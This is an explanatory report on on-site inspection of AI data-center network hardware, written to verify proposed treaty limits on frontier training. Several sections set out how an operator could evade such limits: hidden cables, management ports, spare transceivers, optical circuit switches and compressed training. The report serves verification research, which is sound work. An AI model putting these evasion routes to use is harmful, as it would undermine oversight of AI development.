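# On-Site Inspection of Data-Center Cabling, Optical Transceivers and Switch Inventories

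## Why would inspectors look at cables and switches?

On-site inspection of network hardware is a proposed way to check what an AI data center can do. Inspectors would count the switches, cables and optical modules that connect its computers, trace some of the cables from end to end, and compare the results with the operator's declaration. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements that would let data centers keep running existing AI models but not train new frontier ones. As of December 2026, no such agreement is in force. The proposals cover at length how slow the links between computers should be, but include very little about how to check them.

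The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means searching for good values for those numbers. The machines run text through the model, compare its predictions with the text that actually follows, and work out which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. These adjustments are called gradients. There is one per parameter, so a full set takes up about as much space as the model itself. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. The parameters don't change, and the input and output are text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words) of about two bytes each.

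Training a model and serving it to users both run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as GPUs. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so the operator spreads each copy over several, sometimes over a hundred or more, and traffic within that group is heavy in both cases. Training also requires traffic between copies. To finish training in months, a developer runs many copies side by side and feeds each one different text, an arrangement called data parallelism. Each copy then computes different gradients. If each applied only its own, the copies would drift apart and the developer would end up with many badly trained models, so at every step the copies average their gradients and all apply the same update. Copies that serve users have no gradients to share. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) point out in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that the inputs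 and outputs of one inference copy do not depend on any other copy, so an operator can disconnect a copy from the rest and it will keep answering.

An AI data center usually has three networks. The scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connects accelerators within a rack or a few racks at very high speed. The backend network connects accelerators across racks and is mainly for training, though some operators also use it during inference to move large intermediate results. The frontend network carries user requests and responses, storage traffic, and model files sent to the accelerators.

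A pod is a group of accelerators with fast links among themselves but only slow links to the outside. A pod big enough to hold one copy of a model can serve users, but if its outside link is slow enough, it cannot keep up its share of the gradient exchange needed to train a model across pods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find this kind of inspection attractive because the inspector only needs to see how the operator has connected the chips, without access to code, model weights or user data.

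### How slow is slow enough?

Scher and Thiergart worked through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it largely in groups of 128 Nvidia H100 accelerators, with each group holding one copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart took 128 as the pod size.

A full set of gradients, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, is about 810 GB. One training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive 810 GB in that time, or about 131 GB/s in each direction.

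The inference estimate starts from Meta's figure of about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which scales to 40,000 on 128 GPUs. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits can identify any token, and the input comes to 85 KB/s per pod. Output is slower, at about 17 KB/s, so a limit has to accommodate the input rate. Gradients need roughly 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as tokens.

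A cheater, however, would use methods researchers have developed in which copies synchronize less often and compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold saving from each of these changes, which lowers the requirement from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. To make even this kind of training about a hundred times slower while leaving room for tokens, they chose a limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s (network engineers count in bits, and a byte is eight bits). The table compares these rates with the capacity of a single 400 Gb/s link, their example of standard high-bandwidth communication.

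| Per pod, in each direction | Rate | Multiple of the suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for inference | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB/s | 1 |
| Gradients, after the 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 MB/s | about 105 |
| Capacity of one 400 Gb/s link | 50 GB/s | 400,000 |
| Gradients, ordinary training | 131 GB/s | about 1 million |

They also considered another way around the limit. A developer can put successive layers of one huge model on successive pods, so that the pods exchange an intermediate result for each token instead of gradients. At 5,000 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Llama's training run processed about 2.6 million per second. Even with another hundredfold saving, the scheme would be about 2,000 times slower than that run.

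Under the limit, loading Llama into a pod over a 1 Mb/s link would take about 75 days. Any workable version of the limit therefore needs a way to open the link occasionally, and inspectors must be able to tell an authorized opening from an unauthorized one.

Scher and Thiergart offered this 2024 calculation, on a 2024 model, as an illustration, and they named the jump from 16 GPUs to 128 as a major source of error. Estimates of token traffic have since risen a lot. For DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, Sarbakysh and Moskvin put gradients at about 1.3 TB per step in each direction, which over a ten-second step is again around 130 GB/s. They put inference at up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, so a group of 72 GPUs would need about 1.4 MB/s. That is more than ten times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggested, and slightly above the 1 to 10 Mb/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose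 as a default. The company Lucid Computing, whose design appears below, arrives at a limit of 1 Gb/s for a 72-GPU rack, which allows for images and the overhead of encryption and web protocols. The published limits therefore span a factor of a thousand. Gradient traffic is still around 100,000 times token traffic on the DeepSeek figures, but no single number here is settled.

In Scher and Thiergart's example, as few as three ordinary 400 Gb/s links, which together carry 150 GB/s each way, could handle the gradients of a 128-accelerator pod. This is a lower bound, because it assumes that communication overlaps perfectly with computation, and the usual methods of averaging gradients move more data than strictly necessary. With compressed training, the pod needs only about 105 Mb/s, which any basic Ethernet cable can supply. One overlooked cable could therefore be enough to defeat a bandwidth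 limit, and a meter on the declared link would not detect that cable, because the meter measures only its own link.

### What the proposals would have inspectors confirm

The idea goes back to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 described a "fixed set", a small group of chips that are tightly networked together but can't easily be networked with other chips. In Scher and Thiergart's account, the manufacturer builds this restriction into the chips. An inspector would then mostly check that each set is still intact and that no one has added a connection out of it. The difficulty is that the accelerators already in use were made without this restriction.

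Scher and Thiergart's own version works on existing chips. It puts networking equipment with a physical switch between the pod and the rest of the building. The link runs at about 1 Mb/s in one position and at full speed in the other, and anyone standing in front of the equipment must be able to see which position it is in. The operator could use the fast position occasionally to load a model, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would arrive at random, with cameras covering the time between visits, to confirm that the equipment is present and in the right position and that no one has altered the connections around it. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the supply chain for these parts, because someone could tamper with an approved slow cable to make it run faster. They rate the scheme as highly feasible within two years and call verification by inspection and camera "straightforward."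 That may be right for the switch, but it is harder to believe for the cables around it, and they do say that hidden communication devices are still an unresolved problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, has since produced a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any concentration of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would start by establishing whether the chips there are serving existing models or training new ones, and at first they would have continuing physical access for that purpose. The thresholds are amounts of computation, which inspectors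 cannot measure by examining cables. Wiring would be one piece of evidence among several, and would help inspectors judge which training runs the facility could complete in a reasonable time, but not which ones it had carried out.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, includes a more drastic step. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the verification plan has operators physically remove the backend network. This is easier to inspect than a slow network, because the backend ports on the servers should be empty and a cable in any of them is a violation. However, operators who move intermediate results between racks during inference would have to rewrite their software to keep those results inside one rack. Removing the backend network is also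 not sufficient, because the frontend network is fast too. If three 400 Gb/s links per pod can carry the gradients, frontend links could carry them as well, so the frontend needs its own limit. The removal may also be temporary. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that the plan starts with inference only and brings in verified training later, so inspectors might eventually have to certify a network that they had earlier certified as removed.

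Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, also from 2026, has the most detailed layout. Each pod is one rack of 72 GPUs, with a device on its uplink that limits average traffic to 1 Gb/s. A router assigns users' requests to pods at random, so that a cheater cannot easily get data from one chosen pod to another. If two governments distrust each other's equipment, each can supply its own throttling device and the operator can install the two in series. Pods may receive traffic only through the router, so an inspector can check each rack for any outgoing connection other than the one approved uplink. Lucid Computing wants inspectors to look inside the GPU machines, at least at the start, for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. After that it relies on cameras, purpose-built enclosures and random spot checks. The company treats a full analysis of physical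 security as out of scope, and it has not yet built the design or tried to attack it.

Some researchers want to record traffic as well as limit it, so that a verifier can rerun samples and check whether they were inference. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya separates traffic between the data center and the outside world ("north-south") from traffic among the machines inside ("east-west"), and assesses taps for each. Inspectors would still need to check the wiring, because a tap, like a throttle, misses traffic on any cable that bypasses it.

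None of these documents contains a protocol for inspecting network hardware. They don't specify how many links an inspector should check, how to follow a cable through a patch panel (a board of connectors where someone can rearrange connections by hand), or how to treat spare parts. The closest thing is a general list of what data-center inspections might cover, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The list covers chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power, approved chip models, security measures, training records and signs of chip tampering. It does not include cables, transceivers (the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back) or switches, although the paper mentions that a treaty might set a "networking limit."

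The gap matters more because the alternatives are immature. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. On that view, a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down, relying on means such as inspectors and satellites, and switching the data centers back on only once better tools were available. Inspectors might not gain access, however. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (Friedman) objects that American laboratories and data centers are private property and that a president cannot simply order them into an inspection regime.

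### Three claims to test

If inspectors get in, the operator may hand them a port map, the declared list of which port connects to which. The operator is then making three claims: the listed connections are correct, the map covers the whole network, and the network will stay within the limit. Checking each claim takes a different kind of work.

One claim inspectors can check is that the declared links exist. This matters even though a missing link breaks no limit, because the throttle sits on a declared link. If that link is a dummy, the pod's real traffic is going some other way. A listed cable or transceiver that is not in its port is also unaccounted for. This is the easiest claim to test because the list is finite, each entry either matches the hardware or does not, and inspectors can draw a sample from it.

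The whole scheme depends on the claim that no other links exist. The port map is of little help in checking this because it doesn't show undeclared links, so inspectors have to search the equipment itself, including unused ports, cables that leave the row, spare positions on patch panels, and the inside of servers. They also have to consider wireless links. Scher and Thiergart observe that 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to take part in distributed training, and they suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype software monitored the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server, but they acknowledge that a complete monitor would also have to cover every other network card and the separate management network. They want the operator to attest that the monitoring accounts for all links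 between machines, which someone would still have to verify by physical inspection.

The scale of a frontier training run makes cheating somewhat easier to detect, because the cheater would have to hide many cables between pods. Llama's run used the equivalent of 128 pods. At three links per pod, a cheater who wanted to train at ordinary speed would need at least 384 undeclared 400 Gb/s links, plus switches to join them. Compressed training reduces the inspectors' advantage because each pod would need only one slow, inconspicuous cable, but inspectors would still have many cables to find.

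Inspectors would also need to check the claim that the operator has no stock on hand to add more links later, since a network that complies on the day of the visit can be changed within a week. Scher and Thiergart concede that the equipment in their own proposal is easy to change, so a country could easily leave the agreement or break it. The 384 links in the example would take 768 transceivers if they ran over fiber, one at each end, and a storeroom could hold that many. Inspectors cannot insist on finding no spares, because operators need some to replace failed parts. The agreement would have to set a reasonable number of spares for a site of a given size, and inspectors would have to count them. Even an exact count would miss any parts the operator keeps in a warehouse across town.

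## What network equipment does an AI data center contain?

Inspectors could count much of this equipment from the aisle, because the sockets, cables and optical modules are on the outside of the machines. The main example below is the GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 NVIDIA accelerators. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for it, a standard design that customers can copy, with a parts list that includes the number of cables. Operators can depart from the design, so its numbers are a rough guide to what an operator would declare.

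### From one accelerator to another

When an accelerator in one rack sends gradients to an accelerator in another, a backend network card packages the data for the network. The card sits in a compute tray, a flat server that slides into the rack like a drawer. Each tray holds four accelerators and one backend card for each. An inspector can't see the card without pulling out the tray, but can see its socket, a metal-lined slot called a cage. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* places all the network ports of the preceding model, the GB200, at the front of the rack. Norton's *Case Study* (2025) shows the same front cabling for both models.

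The cage takes either a copper cable or a transceiver. A copper cable is thick, with metal plugs fixed to both ends. At these speeds it works over only a few meters, enough to reach another machine in the same rack or the next one. Over longer distances the signal has to travel as light, and the transceiver converts it. The transceiver is a metal module roughly the size of a pack of chewing gum. Most of it sits inside the cage, but the end sticks out, so an inspector can count it. NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware* gives easier inspection as a reason for using plug-in modules and detachable fibers, though the inspection it describes is by technicians. Manufacturers also sell active optical cables, which have a transceiver permanently attached to each end of the fiber. An agreement would have to specify whether one of these counts as one item or three.

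The fiber cable for a 400 Gb/s link usually carries light on eight strands, four in each direction. All eight end in one flat multi-fiber connector (an MPO), about as wide as a fingernail, so an inspector can count connectors instead of strands. The type of fiber and module limits how far away the other end can be. The modules between racks and switches in NVIDIA's GB300 parts list (*Appendix B*) have a range of 50 meters. The modules Cisco (2025) used in its own AI clusters have a range of 500 meters, enough to reach another building.

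The cable may run straight to a switch or stop at a patch panel on the way. The panel has rows of sockets, with one cable plugged into the front of a socket and another into the back. An inspector can count the sockets in use, but a link that passes through two panels consists of three cables, so there can be many more cables than links. A technician can move a plug to a different socket in seconds, and the panel keeps no record of the change because it has no electronics.

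The signal next reaches the leaf switch, a flat metal box with dozens of cages on the front. NVIDIA's *Hardware* lists only management switches and scale-up switches inside a GB200 rack, so every backend link has to leave the rack to reach a leaf switch. At the switch, a second transceiver turns the light back into an electrical signal. The switch reads the address on each packet of data and sends the packet out through another port.

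In a rail-optimized network, accelerators in the same position in each tray connect to the same leaf switch, so a signal between two of them may pass through only that switch. Otherwise, the signal continues to a spine switch, which connects the leaf switches, then to another leaf switch and the receiving rack. Without patch panels, the longer route uses four fiber cables, eight transceivers and three switches. Cisco uses the same switch model for leaf and spine, so an inspector could tell them apart only by what they connect to. Jobs in Cisco's clusters fit within groups of 256 accelerators, and most of their traffic never reaches a spine switch. An agreement that removed only the spine switches would therefore leave each group of 256 able to train together.

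### What is in one rack

The table below combines the GB300 rack contents listed in NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* with the parts list mentioned above. Speeds are for one direction.

| Part | Number per rack | Speed of each | Can an inspector count it without opening anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | | No, only the 18 compute trays that hold them |
| Scale-up switch chips | 18 | | No, only the 9 switch trays that hold them |
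| Scale-up copper links | 1,296 | 400 Gb/s | No |
| Backend network cards | 72 | 800 Gb/s | Their cages, but not the cards |
| Backend transceivers | 72 | 800 Gb/s | Yes |
| Backend fiber cables | 144 | 400 Gb/s | Yes |
| Frontend and storage cards | 18 | about 480 Gb/s | Their cages, but not the cards |
| Frontend and storage transceivers | 36 | 400 Gb/s | Yes |
| Frontend and storage fiber cables | 36 | 400 Gb/s | Yes |
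| Copper management cables | 71 | 1 Gb/s | Yes |

The transceivers in the table are only those in the rack itself. Each link needs another at the switch end.

Each of the 72 accelerators has 18 scale-up links, one to each switch chip, which gives the total of 1,296. The links run through cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack, and the trays plug into the cartridges as they slide in. An inspector can't count these links by eye but may not need to. In the GB200, which uses the same generation of NVLink, each switch chip has 72 ports. Eighteen such chips have 1,296 ports, one for each link, which leaves none for a connection to another rack. Unless someone has altered the cartridges or replaced a switch tray, the scale-up network stays within the rack.

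This makes the rack a convenient size for a pod. All high-speed traffic leaving the rack goes through 108 cages, 72 for the backend and 36 for the frontend and storage. If an agreement allowed each rack only one slow uplink, nearly all of those cages should be empty, and an inspector could check that in minutes. If the agreement banned only the backend network, the rack's eighteen frontend cards, at 480 Gb/s each, could still carry about 1.1 TB/s in each direction, roughly eight times the gradient traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated for DeepSeek-R1.

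The numbers of network cards and cages change from one generation to the next. A GB200 tray has two frontend and storage cards, while a GB300 tray has one. The GB300's successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, still has 72 accelerators per rack, but *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists 144 backend cards and 144 cages, twice as many as in a GB300 rack. Published specifications also differ, with chuanli11 giving the scale-up bandwidth of each Vera Rubin accelerator as 3.6 TB/s and NVIDIA's product page giving it as 3 TB/s. Inspectors would need documentation for the exact model on site, and NVIDIA's product page for Vera Rubin doesn't list its ports.

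AMD's competing rack, Helios, also holds 72 accelerators, each with 18 scale-up connections to separate switch trays. According to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026), each accelerator can have up to 2.4 Tb/s of backend bandwidth, three times as much as in a GB300. Reaching that takes three 800 Gb/s network cards per accelerator, or 216 per rack. Operators can use software to divide the rack's scale-up network into smaller isolated groups. An agreement that capped pods at fewer than 72 accelerators could not rely on these divisions, because an inspector could not see them by looking at the rack and the operator could remove them without touching a cable.

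### Telling the networks apart

An inspector has to know which network a cable belongs to, because the same cable may be normal on one network and a violation on another. Besides the scale-up, backend and frontend networks, a hall usually has a storage network and a management network. The storage network connects the servers to the machines that hold data and model files. Technicians use the management network to monitor, restart and repair machines, even when a server's main software isn't running.

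The server is the easiest place to look. On a GB300 tray, the backend cages take wide OSFP modules, the frontend and storage cages take narrower QSFP112 modules, and the management ports take the plastic RJ45 plugs used in office networks. The scale-up connections are at the back. A socket's shape shows what the designer intended it for, but it may carry other traffic if the operator chooses.

The frontend and storage networks are harder to separate. In the GB300 configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix*, one port of a single card connects to the frontend switches and the other to the storage switches, so a technician could change networks by moving one plug. Cisco first built separate frontend and storage networks, then merged them after studying the traffic. NVIDIA's GB300 design also merges them. The backend has its own switches in the four-rack and eight-rack versions, but the two-rack version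 merges it with the rest, according to NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*. The operator then keeps the networks apart with VLANs, software settings that control which switch ports may exchange traffic. An inspector could not find the boundary between these networks by tracing cables, and would have to read the switch settings and trust that they stay the same.

The hardware at the switch end can look the same on every network. Cisco's backend and the upper layers of its frontend both use 64-port switches, 400 Gb/s transceivers and multi-fiber cables. An inspector who found one of these transceivers in a storeroom could not tell which network it was for.

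The management network is easy to recognize, but its capacity is easy to underestimate. A 1 Gb/s management cable can carry more than nine times the 105 Mb/s that a pod would need for compressed training, by Scher and Thiergart's figures, and the management switches in Cisco's clusters have ports that support 10 Gb/s. Most management cables lead to small control chips rather than to the accelerators, so a cheater would first need a way to pass data through those chips. An unused Ethernet port may offer a more direct route. NVIDIA's GB300 cabling instructions leave one built-in Ethernet port on each tray unconnected and refer to it by its operating-system name, which implies that ordinary software can use it. An inspector who checked only the fiber would miss a cable in that port.

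*AI 2040* proposes removing the backend network altogether. NVIDIA rates that network as optional for pure inference in its GB300 design, and its *Networking Physical Topologies* describes a design without one for the HGX B300, an eight-accelerator server. NVIDIA says this version "cannot be used for any hybrid workflows including model training," but that means only that NVIDIA doesn't intend the frontend network for training. The reasoning for omitting the backend is that a model of up to about 120 billion parameters fits on one accelerator, and a larger one can be spread over the eight in the server. This supports the idea that a data center can serve many models without a backend, but it is weaker evidence for the largest ones. An operator can install the backend later, though NVIDIA warns of "potentially significant downtime and reconfiguration," and inspectors might notice the downtime.

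### Modules that carry two links

If an inspector counts 72 backend transceivers on a GB300 rack, the rack has 144 backend links, because each transceiver carries 800 Gb/s as two separate 400 Gb/s links. NVIDIA's *400Gbps (100G-PAM4) Transceivers and Fiber Parts List* specifies two fiber cables for a module of this kind. In the GB300 design, the two cables go to leaf switches in separate parallel networks, so the accelerator can still use one network if the other fails.

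As of 2026, these twin-port modules are the standard backend part in NVIDIA's GB300 design, and they make the word "port" ambiguous. NVIDIA describes the same GB300 backend card as single-port in some places and dual-port in others. It describes one of its Ethernet switches as having either 64 ports of 800 Gb/s or 128 ports of 400 Gb/s. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA rolls out 800G networking switches* reported that an InfiniBand switch (InfiniBand is an alternative to Ethernet) has 144 ports in 72 cages. If a declaration gave only the number of ports, the inspectors and the operator could disagree by a factor of two without anyone cheating.

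Some fiber cables also split a port into four slower links. NVIDIA's list includes cables for this with one multi-fiber plug at one end and four smaller plugs at the other. Faster modules reduce the count further. In AMD's cost comparison, moving from 800 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s modules halves the number needed at the accelerators' end for the same total bandwidth. A limit on the number of modules would therefore allow more bandwidth with each generation unless it also specified their speed.

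Inspectors can also miss spare capacity in half-used modules. NVIDIA offers a cheaper layout for the HGX B300 in which each accelerator uses only one 400 Gb/s link, and describes the move from one link to two as "seamless." If the operator has already installed twin-port modules, the second link needs only a fiber cable and a free switch port. An inspector should therefore record empty fiber sockets on the modules as well as empty cages.

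### Switches that move light

An optical circuit switch does the job of a patch panel, but software controls the connections. In a common design, light from each incoming fiber hits a tiny mirror, which tilts to direct it into one of many outgoing fibers. Each connection stays in place until someone changes the setting, which takes a fraction of a second. The switch passes the light through without turning it into an electrical signal or reading the data.

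Google has used these switches at large scale since its TPU v4 accelerators. A full TPU v4 machine has 4,096 accelerators in 64 racks. Within a rack, copper cables connect each accelerator directly to its neighbors. Each rack also has 96 optical links to a shared set of 48 optical circuit switches, which can join the racks into one machine or divide them into many smaller ones. Ironwood, the TPU generation released in late 2025, extends the approach to 9,216 accelerators. Google calls the whole machine a pod, but it is far larger than the pods in the proposals for limiting training.

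An inspector could count every cable in such a hall and still not know which racks can communicate. Each fiber ends at an optical circuit switch, where mirrors inside a closed box direct the light. The mirrors can move without anyone touching a cable, so a port map that was correct during the visit could be wrong a minute after the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart wanted a switch whose position anyone standing in front of it could see, and an optical circuit switch does not meet that requirement. For these switches, inspectors would need either a trustworthy record of every setting or permission to disconnect the fibers that should not be in use.

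### Switches with the optics inside

In an ordinary switch, electrical signals cross the circuit board from the switch chip to transceivers at the front, which convert them to light. Co-packaged optics do this conversion right next to the chip, so the fibers plug into the switch itself and that end of the link has no separate transceiver. The main purpose is to save electricity. Shainer (2025), in a presentation for NVIDIA, put the power used by transceivers at 40 MW in an AI data center with 100,000 servers, compared with 2.3 MW in a traditional cloud data center with the same number of servers. Shainer's co-packaged design also uses two lasers for every 1.6 Tb/s, while plug-in modules use eight.

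Co-packaged optics remove a useful visual check. An ordinary switch port can't carry light without a transceiver, and an inspector can see when its cage is empty. On a co-packaged switch, every port has built-in optics and needs only a fiber. A cheater would also have fewer transceivers to hide. The 384 undeclared links in the earlier example would need only half as many, because only the server end would still use plug-in modules. A Vera Rubin rack has 144 cages for these modules, by chuanli11's count. Inspectors could still count modules at the servers, but at the switch they would have to count fibers.

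By 2026 co-packaged optics were part of NVIDIA's product line. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* shows a co-packaged Spectrum-X switch among the hardware NVIDIA unveiled for the Vera Rubin platform. One version has 512 ports of 800 Gb/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, eight times as many as the 64-port switch in the GB300 design. The number of these switches that operators have installed is not known from the launch, and data centers built to the GB300 design use plug-in transceivers at both ends of an optical link. Inspectors would probably find both kinds of optics for years, sometimes in the same building.

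## How many switches, cables and transceivers should a cluster have?

If inspectors know how many accelerators a data center has and how the operator arranged the network, they can calculate how many switches, cables and transceivers it should contain and compare the totals with their count on site. Either a surplus or a shortage would need an explanation. If there is a shortage, the missing parts may be in use somewhere the inspectors have not looked.

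The calculation is simplest for a fat-tree, a layered network with enough links between layers for all accelerators to communicate at full speed. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes fat-trees as widely used but extremely expensive at the largest scales, and this expense is one reason some operators build slightly different networks.

### The arithmetic of a fat-tree

Data-center networks once used larger and more specialized switches in their upper layers. In *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008) proposed building every layer from the same ordinary switch, which also makes it easy to calculate how many parts a network needs.

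Suppose every switch has k ports and every accelerator has one backend port of the same speed. In a two-layer fat-tree, each leaf switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for spine switches, so it can send as much data up to the spines as it receives from the accelerators. Each leaf therefore serves k/2 accelerators, and N accelerators need 2N/k leaves. The leaves have N cables going up, one for each accelerator. Each spine uses all k of its ports for these cables, so the network needs N/k spines. In total, the network has 3N/k switches and 2N cables, with N cables between the accelerators and leaves and N between the leaves and spines.

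The number of ports on each switch limits the size of the network, because every leaf needs a cable to every spine. A spine with k ports can connect to at most k leaves, which together serve up to k²/2 accelerators. With 64-port switches, the maximum is 2,048 accelerators.

A bigger fat-tree needs a third layer, the core. The spines use half their ports to connect to the core, so the network needs as many spines as leaves, 2N/k of each. The core switches have no layer above them, so they can use all their ports for spines, and N/k of them are enough. The total is 5N/k switches and 3N links. The leaves and spines form groups with k/2 of each, and each group serves k²/4 accelerators. Each core switch has one cable to each group, so the network can have at most k groups, or k³/4 accelerators. At that size, it has 5k²/4 switches.

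| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Most accelerators | k²/2 | k³/4 |
| Most accelerators with 64-port switches | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| Switches for N accelerators | 3N/k | 5N/k |
| Links for N accelerators | 2N | 3N |
| Transceivers, if every link end has its own | 4N | 6N |

A cluster of 2,048 accelerators, in 256 servers of eight, needs 96 switches with 64 ports each, of which 64 are leaves and 32 are spines. Each leaf has 32 cables to accelerators and one to each spine. The network has 4,096 cables in total, and 8,192 transceivers if every cable end has its own.

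### Do real clusters match?

Published counts fit the formulas closely. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for H100 accelerators, has exactly the numbers in this example. Cisco published parts lists for two clusters that it built and uses. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes a three-layer cluster on which Imbue trained a language model. The cluster had 4,088 accelerators, but the formula uses 4,096 because Imbue reserved some connections for the machines that manage the network.

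| Cluster | Accelerators | Switches, formula | Switches, published | Links, formula | Links, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 256 | 12 | 12 | 512 | 512 |
| Cisco | 512 | 24 | 24 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| NVIDIA design | 2,048 | 96 | 96 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Imbue | 4,088 | 320 | 320 | 12,288 | "over 12,000" |

Transceiver counts are harder to match, partly because lists differ in what they include. Cisco lists 768 for its 256-accelerator backend, where the formula gives 1,024, because it counts the 64 in each of the 12 switches but not the 256 at the servers. Link counts can differ for the same reason. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind a large Chinese model, gives 2,048 links for a 96-switch network because it counts only links between switches. A declaration would have to state which transceivers and links it counts.

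Twin-port modules, which serve two links each, change the transceiver count too. In NVIDIA's *Major Components* for 127 H100 servers, the 48 switches and 2,040 cables match the formulas, but those links have only 2,044 transceivers, about half the predicted number. The version for 256 of the newer B300 servers lists 64 leaves, 32 spines and 8,192 transceivers for 2,048 accelerators. These counts are the same as in the worked example, but the network has twice the bandwidth, with two 400 Gb/s links per accelerator and 128 ports per switch. Only the cable count differs, at 8,192 instead of 4,096.

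The N in the formulas is the number of backend ports, which may differ from the number of accelerators. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSeek built a cluster of 10,000 A100 accelerators with 122 switches, using one network card per server of eight accelerators. The paper estimates that NVIDIA's standard design would need 1,320 switches for the same number of accelerators. An inspector who knew only the number of accelerators could therefore misjudge the number of switches by a factor of ten.

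The number of ports per switch, k, can also change. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) assumes a switch that an operator can set up with 64 ports of 1.6 Tb/s, 512 ports of 200 Gb/s, or two settings in between. A two-layer network of these switches serves up to 2,048 accelerators with 64 ports per switch and up to 131,072 with 512, though each port then has an eighth of the bandwidth. Inspectors would need to record each switch's port setting as well as its model.

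Operators also have legitimate reasons to install more than the minimum. To spread traffic evenly, NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* advises customers to install all of a standard block's leaf switches and leaf-to-spine cables even if they buy too few servers to fill the block. Another NVIDIA parts list, for a network with 4,608 accelerator links, has 36 spines, although 32 of that design's 144-port switches would be enough. The extra four leave 576 ports free. NVIDIA's *Major Components* for that network also gives 2,034 twin-port modules, but 4,608 links need 2,304, so someone probably swapped two digits. An inspector relying on that figure would count 270 excess transceivers in a cluster that had the correct number.

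Google's TPU clusters are not fat-trees, so their link and switch counts are calculated differently. The 64 accelerators in a TPU v4 rack form a 4×4×4 cube. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, which gives 96 per rack. Each link goes to the same optical circuit switch as the matching link on the opposite face, so a rack uses two ports on each of the 48 switches. Sixty-four racks use 128 ports per switch, the largest number that Feng and colleagues give for this design.

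### Fewer links between the layers

Many operators save money through oversubscription, which means giving each leaf fewer cables to the spines than to the accelerators. At a ratio of 3:1, a 64-port leaf has 48 cables to accelerators and 16 to spines. The 2,048 accelerators in the example would then need 43 leaves, 11 spines and about 2,730 links, instead of 64, 32 and 4,096. Accelerators on the same leaf can still communicate at full speed, but if all of them send data through the spines at once, each gets a third of its normal bandwidth.

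An operator can also use the savings to connect more accelerators. In Feng and colleagues' cost comparison, 8,192 transceivers can connect either 2,048 accelerators at full speed with 96 switches, or 3,072 accelerators at 3:1 oversubscription with 80 switches. (These figures are for one of the 36 parallel copies of each network in their table.) Inspectors therefore also need the numbers of accelerators and switches to tell the two networks apart.

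Oversubscription does little to prevent training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's cluster had groups of 3,072 accelerators, with full bandwidth inside each group and 7:1 oversubscription between groups. At 400 Gb/s per accelerator, a group could still send about 22 TB/s to the others. That is more than 160 times the 131 GB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for one set of Llama's gradients, and a group needs to send only one set because the copies of the model inside it can average their gradients first. Meta arranged its training so that data parallelism, which produces this traffic, used the most distant connections.

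DeepSeek's older cluster had even less bandwidth between its two halves. To avoid paying for a third layer of switches, DeepSeek built two fat-trees, each with about 600 servers and nearly 5,000 accelerators, and joined them with a small number of links. When a job used both halves, DeepSeek's software arranged the traffic so that only one pair of servers communicated between them. Each server had a single 200 Gb/s network card, so at most 25 GB/s crossed in each direction. An and colleagues report that even jobs on the entire cluster ran efficiently. However, DeepSeek designed the cluster in 2021, when most of the models it trained were far smaller than Llama, so the same link might be too slow for a frontier model now.

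### The same parts in sixteen separate pods

Now suppose an agreement requires the operator to split the 2,048 accelerators into 16 isolated pods of 128. Each pod gets its own small fat-tree with four leaves and two spines. *HammingMesh* (2022), a paper on cheaper training networks, also uses six switches for a 128-port tree. Sixteen pods need 64 leaves, 32 spines and 4,096 links, the same totals as the single network.

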